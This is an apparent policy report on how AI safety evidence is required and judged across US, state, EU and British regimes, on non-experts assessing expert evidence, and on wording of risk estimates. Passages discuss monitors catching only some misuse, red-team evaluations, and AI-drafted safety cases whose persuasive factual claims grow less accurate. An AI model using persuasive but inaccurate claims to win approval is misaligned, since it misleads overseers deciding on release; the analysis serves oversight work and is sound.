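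On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers that each company is supposed to have: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The accord creates no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. At a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

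The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, which is easier than finding out whether a model is safe. If a company's monitor is supposed to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, and an audit confirms that it does, the company passes. The accord contains no detailed standards that would let an auditor object that half is too low.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this flexibility as an advantage. Companies can choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license any, and the audits would help courts distinguish carelessness from genuine accidents. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might also punish a company that broke them. This would be a real sanction if it worked, but it would not require companies to promise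 enough in the first place.

### California, New York and Illinois

State law is more demanding than federal policy because it requires developers to disclose evidence. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

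The law also covers models that a company keeps for its own staff. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

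SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of the ways the law lists, such as a cyber-attack or help with a biological weapon. This definition identifies the risks that developers must address but does not set an acceptable probability for them. A developer could comply whether it promised to keep the yearly chance of such an incident below one in a million or gave no number at all.

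The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a specific commitment than a vague one. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Publication makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, but developers do not have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

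SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to produce the evidence that legislators need for later laws, much as Casper and colleagues defend process rules.

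This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but its long-term strength depends on whether the checking happens. Singer and colleagues themselves think California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Several people involved in the report have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law. One author now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives developers' reports, and one of the report's advisers works at OpenAI. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from people with less connection to the industry, though they don't make the argument wrong.

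New York came close to setting a limit on risk. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

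American courts have long experience deciding what counts as an "unreasonable risk." In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on extra safeguards that would prevent a $100 billion disaster. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million, so releasing the model without the safeguards is unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the developer can reasonably do without them.

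Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these two cases apart, so the burden of proof would have mattered more than the wording. A developer would have judged the risk itself before release. If the state disagreed, it would probably have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, using evidence held mostly by the developer. The ban might still have made companies more careful, because directors would have known that a judge could examine their reasons. Judges will not have that role under the disclosure rules that replaced the ban.

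According to Singer and colleagues, California's SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315. The obvious next step for these states is to require independent audits. SB 53 requires developers to describe any use of outside evaluators, but not to use them. An audit requirement could fix this, but legislators would have to decide what auditors should examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will approve a company that followed a bad one.

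As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it, because it would have given them a defence in injury lawsuits. However, the private certifiers would have set much of the standard of proof, and developers would have preferred lenient ones. The attorney general would have needed enough expertise to identify lenient certifiers and withdraw their approval. An injured person would also have faced a harder case in court because of a judgement by a certifier the developer had chosen.

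### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to argue that a model is safe enough. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

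The Act does not specify how much risk may remain. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives some guidance on this. Companies that sign it must set and justify criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this by dividing the risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and identifying a tier that the model must not reach. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for ways the model might improve after release. A company that finds the risk unacceptable must not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk.

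The developer of Model M, for instance, might define one tier as giving a novice useful hints about making a toxin and the next as guiding the novice through the whole process. It could treat the risk as acceptable as long as the model stays clearly below the second tier. It would then have to explain why it chose that limit, how far below it the model is, and why 300 failed attempts to get help are enough to show this. Such an explanation would be similar to a safety case and considerably more than SB 53 requires.

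Before releasing the model, the company assesses its own argument and sends it to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The company doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Office then assesses the argument, and if officials are not satisfied, they can demand more information or test the model themselves. The Commission can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

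The EU divides the burden of proof between the developer and the Commission. The developer has to submit a justification before release, so a company that submits nothing is in breach even if its model is harmless. But the Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If the evidence leaves officials unsure whether the risk is acceptable, the model may already be in use while they investigate.

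The Code also does not specify how sure a developer must be that its model's risk is below the acceptable level. A company that is 90% sure and another that is 99.9% sure could both describe the risk as acceptable, and they could set that level differently. The AI Office receives arguments from every signatory, so it can compare them. Over several years it could develop a consistent view of what counts as an adequate justification, much as British courts gradually gave meaning to "reasonably practicable". How much companies and the public can learn from these judgements depends on how much the Office publishes.

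The Code goes further than California on external review. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified testers, but a developer could exploit it by not searching hard. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

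### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but does not regulate them. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements, and it cannot stop a release if it finds problems. Its findings can still influence a developer that wants to know about a problem, or a minister deciding whether public services should use a model.

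Access can also depend on other governments. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

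*Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), a House of Commons committee report published in November 2026, raises two problems: acceptable risk is undefined, and evidence from before release is missing. Ministers could require developers to submit their evaluations before release, but officials would still have no agreed way to judge the results. If ministers instead announced how much risk is acceptable, nobody would know which models exceeded the limit without those evaluations. By convention, the government replies to such reports within two months, so a reply would be due by January 2027.

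Defining acceptable risk is politically harder, because a minister who names a figure accepts that some people may be harmed. Britain already sets such figures for nuclear power, and ministers responsible for AI could adopt the structure of those rules without the numbers. Developers would have to reduce serious risks as far as reasonably practicable and show their reasoning to a regulator, and the courts would settle disputes.

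### Where the rules leave the standard of proof

None of the regimes below states a standard of proof.

| Regime | What the developer must show, to whom and when | Who judges whether the evidence is strong enough | If the developer does not show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Nothing is compulsory. Participants give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal officials, by criteria they have not published | The order has no penalty, but the Commerce Department has separately used export controls |
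| US, White House accord | That its internal controls work, to an outside auditor and a board committee. No link to any particular release | The auditor and the committee | No penalty in the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might act on broken promises |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and a summary of risk assessments, to the public by the time of release. Summaries of risks from internal use go to the state | The developer, which chooses its own thresholds | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure rules or of its own framework |
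| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosures similar to California's | The developer, since the ban on "unreasonable risk" was dropped | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | That systemic risks are acceptable by criteria it has justified, to the AI Office before release | The developer first, then the AI Office, with the Court of Justice reviewing fines | Restriction or withdrawal of the model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
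| Britain | Nothing is compulsory. The AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement | The developer, which may take account of the institute's findings | No penalty |

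## Can people without technical training judge this evidence?

Laws and company frameworks let whoever reads the evidence decide how much proof is enough, and many of those readers could not repeat the tests themselves. Courts have long had a similar problem. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a federal judge, asked how jurors could choose between two experts when the court needed experts because jurors lacked their knowledge. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) quotes his question and reviews research on how well jurors handle expert evidence.

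The board of Model M must follow the developer's argument, spot flaws in it, judge whether the people behind it are reliable, and weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. A director may be good at some of these tasks but not others. For example, she could easily understand the argument that attackers will fail because evaluators failed 300 times, but not notice that the evaluators worked only in English.

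### Following an argument

Jurors usually seem able to follow technical evidence. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about causation and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

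Hans also describes a study by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert of 13 unusually long or technical trials. Lempert judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one trade secrets case, the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict because they could settle the dispute fairly without a chemist's understanding. Similarly, a director can decide about Model M without knowing how to grow a virus. She needs to know what the evaluators tried, what happened, and why the developer thinks attackers would do no better.

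In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries had heard. The judges agreed with the juries 78% of the time. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, since a judge and a jury who each convicted 80% of defendants at random would agree in 68% of criminal trials. More usefully, the study found that judges and juries disagreed about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. If jurors' confusion were the main cause of disagreement, complex trials should have produced more of it. But the judges may have misunderstood some of the same evidence, since few of them were scientists either.

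Jurors can understand an argument and still reach the wrong conclusion because the argument leaves something out. In one of the less defensible verdicts that Lempert studied, several people were suing over asbestosis, a lung disease. Their expert said that the disease was progressive, so the jury awarded damages as if all of them would become as ill as the sickest. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called nobody to explain this. A board that hears only from management is in a worse position than that jury, because nobody in the room has the job of pointing out what management has left out.

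Irrelevant technical detail can also make a bad argument more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and others did little more than restate the finding. The researchers added remarks about the brain to some of the explanations without improving their logic. People without training found the explanations more satisfying with these remarks, especially the bad explanations. Students taking a neuroscience course made the same mistake, but experts did not.

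A system card could describe a monitoring system in impressive detail but omit how many attacks the system misses. A director who suspects this can ask management to make the argument again without the detail, and can conclude that the detail was not evidence if the argument is just as strong.

### Spotting a flaw

People without training do much worse when they have to find a mistake themselves. Most of the evidence comes from American courts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for deciding whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. It suggested considering whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, what controls the method has, and how often it gives wrong answers. Koehler (2019) calls this guidance "sensible, but vague" and says judges should look to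 the wider scientific community for help applying it.

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, found overwhelming support for judges' role in screening scientific evidence. But only 5% of the judges clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The researchers had to decide which answers showed clear understanding, and a judge who explains a term badly in an interview might still ask a sensible question in court. The error-rate result is still worrying, because a board cannot tell how much to trust a passed test without knowing how many unsafe models the test would catch.

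In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges more directly by asking whether they would admit an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about a study that had no control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or had an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the outcome.

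| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it |
|---|---|
| Sound | 17% |
| No control group | 11% |
| Confound | 17% |
| Possible experimenter bias | 24% |

The differences were too small to show that the judges had noticed the flaws. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal also made no difference. The judges rejected most of the evidence, but they rejected the sound study about as often as the flawed ones. A board that refused 83% of models regardless of the evidence would release few unsafe ones, but reading the evidence would not improve its decisions.

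Scientific training helped only a little. Judges who had it rated the confounded study lower than other judges did, but they were no better at spotting the missing control group or the possible bias. When Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers the same materials, 95% said they would try to have the evidence excluded, and the lawyers criticised the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones.

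Jurors had similar difficulties. *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias* (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2008) gave 248 jury-eligible adults a summary of a harassment trial that included one of the four kinds of study. Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the sound one but did not notice the confound or the experimenter bias, and none of the flaws affected their verdicts. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) found the same pattern in the quality ratings of 223 people who read about a child abuse trial.

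A missing control group can mislead readers of AI evaluations too. In the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, four people with access to AI completed the core tasks, but so did five people without it. An official who saw only the first figure could have been alarmed.

These experiments probably understate what people can do in a real decision, because the participants read short summaries alone and had nothing at stake. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* warns that such conditions could explain its own finding that the quality of a study's methods had no effect on judgements of guilt. Real jurors also hear the other side challenge the evidence, although this does not reliably help. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice when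 a study lacked a control group, but not when it measured the wrong thing. Hearing opposing experts often made jurors doubt both, even when one had good evidence.

A non-expert can sometimes expose a flaw with a simple question. *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert how often his method was wrong. The expert said never, because juries had convicted the defendant in every case where he had testified. Nobody needs to understand forensic science to see that this is a bad answer. A director could ask how evaluators know that their test catches dangerous models. If they reply that no model has caused a disaster after passing the test, they are making much the same mistake.

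Experts misjudge evidence too. CSAFE (2025), an American centre for research on forensic evidence, found that judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy rated research more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. An AI researcher who has argued for years that models are safe, or that they are dangerous, may therefore find flaws mainly in the other side's evidence.

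### The Nimrod safety case

Some flaws are obvious to anyone who reads the document, but organisations can still miss them. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the Ministry of Defence came to accept the safety case for the aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan. BAE Systems did most of the work on the safety case, and a project team at the ministry completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

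BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards it identified open and more than 30% unclassified, often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At a 2004 meeting with the ministry, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and did not disclose how much remained to be done. The ministry's team had assigned a fairly junior person to manage the project and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ did not read them at all, but supported the decision to accept the work. The ministry's team later classed the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct as tolerable, and investigators blamed that duct for the accident.

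Recognising how dangerous that duct was required engineering knowledge, but finding that a large share of the hazards was still open only required counting them. With hindsight, investigators may be too hard on people who overlooked one hazard among many, but that does not excuse accepting a report as finished without checking whether it was. The ministry's team also included people with technical expertise, so the failure cannot be explained simply as experts misleading non-experts.

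Each organisation could be reassured by the involvement of the others. *The Gatekeeper Effect* found something similar in an experiment with mock jurors, who were less critical of expert evidence presented in a trial than of the same evidence presented outside court. Telling them that a judge had evaluated the evidence made no further difference, apparently because they had already assumed it. A company's directors may likewise assume that the internal safety group has checked the evaluations, while the group assumes that the evaluators have checked them. A director can ask what each group read and understand the answer without technical knowledge.

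### Choosing between experts

If the directors cannot find the flaws themselves, they can try to work out whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) disputed the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. He considered a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, and who has no opinion of her own that she is willing to rely on. Even if she cannot assess their arguments, she may have reasons to think that one of them is more reliable.

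Goldman listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. All five are harder to use with AI evaluators than with, say, heart surgeons.

A novice can't check most of the claims experts make in a debate, but if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show good coaching. In debates about AI, the developer also usually has access to test results and versions of the model that its critics have never seen, so a critic who knows a lot about AI may still lose because she lacks that access.

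Agreement from other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose the directors think Model M has a 50% chance of being safe, and that an evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. An approval is then three times as likely if the model is safe, so it raises the directors' estimate to 75%. A second approval from an equally good evaluator who makes unrelated mistakes raises it to 90%. But if the second evaluator just repeats the first one's conclusion, the estimate should stay at 75%.

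Goldman showed that this holds even if the second expert does not always follow the first. What matters is whether the second is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In probability notation, write X(H) for the first expert believing a claim H, and Y(H) for the second believing it. The second opinion adds support only if

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

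If an expert would agree with a claim 80% of the time whether or not it is true, the expert's agreement is no evidence for it. Suppose the directors are 75% confident that the first evaluator was right to approve Model M, and that a second evaluator would confirm 90% of the first one's correct approvals but only 60% of the mistaken ones. If the second evaluator confirms the approval, the directors' confidence should rise to about 82%.

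In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If a government laboratory relies on METR's conclusions because it knows which evaluators do good work, its agreement is some evidence that METR's work is good, even if the laboratory ran no tests. The directors should still ask whether a second evaluator ran its own tests or only read the first one's report. In a field as small as AI evaluation, they should expect many experts to have learned from the same people.

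Credentials are a form of agreement too, since established experts award them. They are most useful in professions where people have had time to learn which training produces good work. AI evaluation is so new that a computer science degree is weak evidence that someone can draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

Information about experts' interests is often easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The money may have distorted the results, or companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of drugs that already looked promising. Either explanation is a reason to treat a favourable company-sponsored study as weaker evidence than it seems.

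Many AI evaluators depend on developers for money, and others for access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company won't let it test the next model. A report that goes against the evaluator's interests is therefore especially informative. Goldman also describes biases that affect a whole field, such as researchers exaggerating the strength of their evidence to attract funding. That could apply to researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI as well as to the companies that sell it, so having no contract with a developer doesn't make someone neutral.

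Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. An ordinary person can't predict an eclipse, but she can see on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An astronomer who keeps being right must know something she doesn't. In AI, an evaluator could predict that nobody will break a model's safeguards within three months of release, and anyone could later check whether that was right.

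Rare disasters do not provide this kind of record. Suppose an evaluator says that each of 20 models has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. If that is correct and the risks are independent, there is an 82% chance that none of the models will cause one. If the true risk is 3% for each model, the chance is still 54%. Twenty releases without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the evaluator had not underestimated the risk by a factor of three. Wrongly refusing to release a model leaves even less of a record, because nobody sees what would have happened after release.

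*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements in such disputes. That seems too bleak in general, since people do learn which mechanics can fix a car. It is more accurate for AI evaluators, who often have no track record that a novice can check and may depend on each other or on the developer. The directors can still learn to distrust particular reports, even if they can't establish which expert is right.

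### Direct evidence about AI

The judges and jurors in these experiments assessed psychology and forensic science, and none had to decide whether to release an AI system. Their results are a reason to expect directors and ministers to miss some technical flaws in a safety case, but do not measure how many.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022), by Anamaria Crisan and colleagues, comes closer to the board's situation. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The researchers interviewed 30 people as they worked through different versions of one. Some were specialists, and others were analysts who used AI models in their work without formal training in machine learning. The researchers collected participants' opinions about how understandable and trustworthy the cards were. They did not test whether participants could make correct deployment decisions,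 and a reader who finds a document clear may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Researchers could test this without knowing whether any real model is safe. They could give one group of directors a report of 300 distinct attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and another group a report of 300 attempts made by rewording ten ideas 30 times each. If both groups approved the model equally often, the directors would have missed a large difference in the strength of the evidence. Running the same experiment with AI specialists would show how much expertise helps.

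### When AI helps to write the safety case

Developers can now use AI models to draft the arguments that boards and officials read. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive models were generally those that packed their answers with factual claims, and training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. These findings may be relevant to safety cases, which also consist largely of factual claims that readers cannot easily check.

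A developer can mislead a board unintentionally. Its staff might ask a model to make the safety case clearer, then keep the version that colleagues find most convincing. Suppose a board rejects 60% of safety cases for unsafe models and 20% of those for safe ones, and better writing cuts these rates to 30% and 5%. If 500 of 10,000 models are unsafe, the board would approve 7,800 models before the change, of which 200 (2.6%) are unsafe. After the change, it would approve 9,375, of which 350 (3.7%) are unsafe. The board would wrongly reject fewer safe models, but each model it approved would be more likely to be unsafe.

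AI also weakens one of Goldman's sources of evidence. Answering every objection well is a sign of expertise only if non-experts find it hard. A developer's representative with a capable AI model can produce a plausible answer to almost any objection within seconds, even if no one at the company has investigated it.

Neither study tested safety cases, and people deciding whether to donate may be easier to persuade than directors who could face a lawsuit. Critics can also use AI to find weaknesses in the developer's argument and explain them to the board. This may help, but the directors would then have to choose between two highly persuasive arguments. They would learn more by asking for the test records behind a claim and having someone check a few of them than by comparing how convincing the arguments are.

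### Who should decide how much risk is worth taking?

Even if evaluators could prove that Model M had exactly a 3% chance of being unsafe, the decision whether to release it would still depend on how bad the harm would be compared with the benefit of a safe release. Technical experts can help estimate how many people might die in an attack, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how many deaths would be too many, or whether a benefit to one group justifies a danger to another.

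Lay people do make factual mistakes about risk, but many of their disagreements with experts are about what matters, and knowing more about the technology does not settle those. This is the best argument against letting only experts make deployment decisions. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises research on public attitudes to technology. Experts' ratings of how risky an activity was closely followed the number of deaths it caused each year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk also reflected other things, such as whether an accident could kill many people at once or threaten future generations.

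Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they should require depends on how serious a mistake would be. An AI evaluator makes such a judgement when she chooses how large a safety margin to leave below a capability threshold. When the board reads that a model is "below the threshold", the evaluator may already have made part of the decision that the directors thought was theirs. The directors can ask for the score, the margin and the reasons for choosing that margin.

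Technical experts have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, but neither does a developer's board. Shareholders normally choose the directors, who often have a financial interest in the release, and most of the people who would bear the risk have no say in that choice. A minister has a better claim, because voters can remove a government that takes risks they reject. But voters can judge the government's decision only if it tells them how much risk it accepted.

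## How should uncertainty be reported to people who must decide?

Directors and ministers who decide how much risk to accept depend on technical staff to tell them how large it is. Staff can analyze the risk well and still mislead them, because ordinary words for probability mean different things to different readers.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled putting the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed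 to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to 11 common phrases, but found that their information could not support such fine distinctions, so they settled on five levels. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin of between 6 and 12 points. Kent warned readers to consider the reverse of such statements. If analysts wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a one in four chance that he would. A board told that a model is "unlikely" to help an attacker could be accepting a similar chance.

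Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible" only for events whose chances they could not estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective. OpenAI used "cannot rule out" in much the same way when it announced that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. The phrase gives readers a reason to prepare but no estimate of how likely the danger is.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought that expressions such as "may well" conveyed a useful shade of meaning and that numbers gave language a false precision. They also expected many readers to ignore careful definitions, and Kent admitted that many did. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. According to the introductory note to a later copy of Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgements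 "did not prevail".

### Printing the number beside the word

Experiments suggest that readers can misinterpret probability words even when they can look up the definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, publishes a table defining its seven terms for likelihood. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had intended. Some could open the table at any time.

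Even in that group, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who never saw the table. For "unlikely", which means below 33%, the figures were 24% and 9%. The test is strict, since a reader fails if either end of the range is wrong. The researchers had also rewritten some sentences to include double negatives, which probably made the low-probability terms harder to interpret but can't explain the result for "very likely".

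Readers understand probability terms better when the number is next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made interpretations of the terms more similar across languages.

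Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, even with the figures in front of them. Budescu attributes this to some readers letting their own opinion of the event affect their estimate of what the authors meant. A director who already believes that a model is safe may similarly read a warning as milder than its writer intended.

Budescu also proposes redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues tested definitions based on what Americans mean by the words, British and Australian readers' interpretations matched them about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. Redefining the terms is sensible for climate reports but would help AI boards less, because boards need to distinguish between very small probabilities, and the new definitions of "very likely" and "very unlikely" are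 wider and less extreme.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a numerical scale. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their analysts, uses some of the same words as the IPCC but defines them differently.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
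| Very likely | Above 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Above 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the scale intelligence analysts use but only "unlikely" on the one climate scientists use. A developer that borrows either scale has to name it, or a reader who knows the other will misunderstand.

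Neither scale is fine enough for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, and the American scale stops at 1%. If a board has set a limit of 1 in 100,000, it needs a numerical estimate of the risk, because no term on either scale could show whether a model is within the limit.

Both organisations also separate likelihood from confidence in the analysis. The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A reader told "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily remember only "high" or only "unlikely".

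How much confidence an estimate deserves affects what a board should do with it. Suppose two reports each put the chance that a model is unsafe at 2%. One follows months of varied testing by several teams, and the other is a guess made after a weekend. If the board had to make a final decision today, it might treat the two reports alike. But another month of testing could easily change the weekend estimate to 0.2% or 20%, and would probably not change the first one much. Low confidence is therefore a reason to wait and learn more, but a board can't tell from the 2% alone that confidence is low.

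### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system card for its model Opus 5 rated overall alignment risk "very low". Its card for Opus 5.5 rated misalignment risk "low". Neither rating contains a number, so one reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, because a "low" risk could be a tiny chance of a disaster or a large chance of a nuisance. The IPCC and intelligence scales would not resolve this, since they cover only likelihood.

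The two ratings also may not cover the same thing. "Overall alignment risk" sounds like the total risk, after safeguards, from a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. "Misalignment risk" could mean that total, or only the risk from the model's own tendencies. A director who sees the rating change from "very low" to "low" therefore can't tell whether the newer model is more dangerous, Anthropic counted more dangers, or its staff chose more cautious wording. She may want stronger safeguards if the model is more dangerous, but a change in wording alone wouldn't require them.

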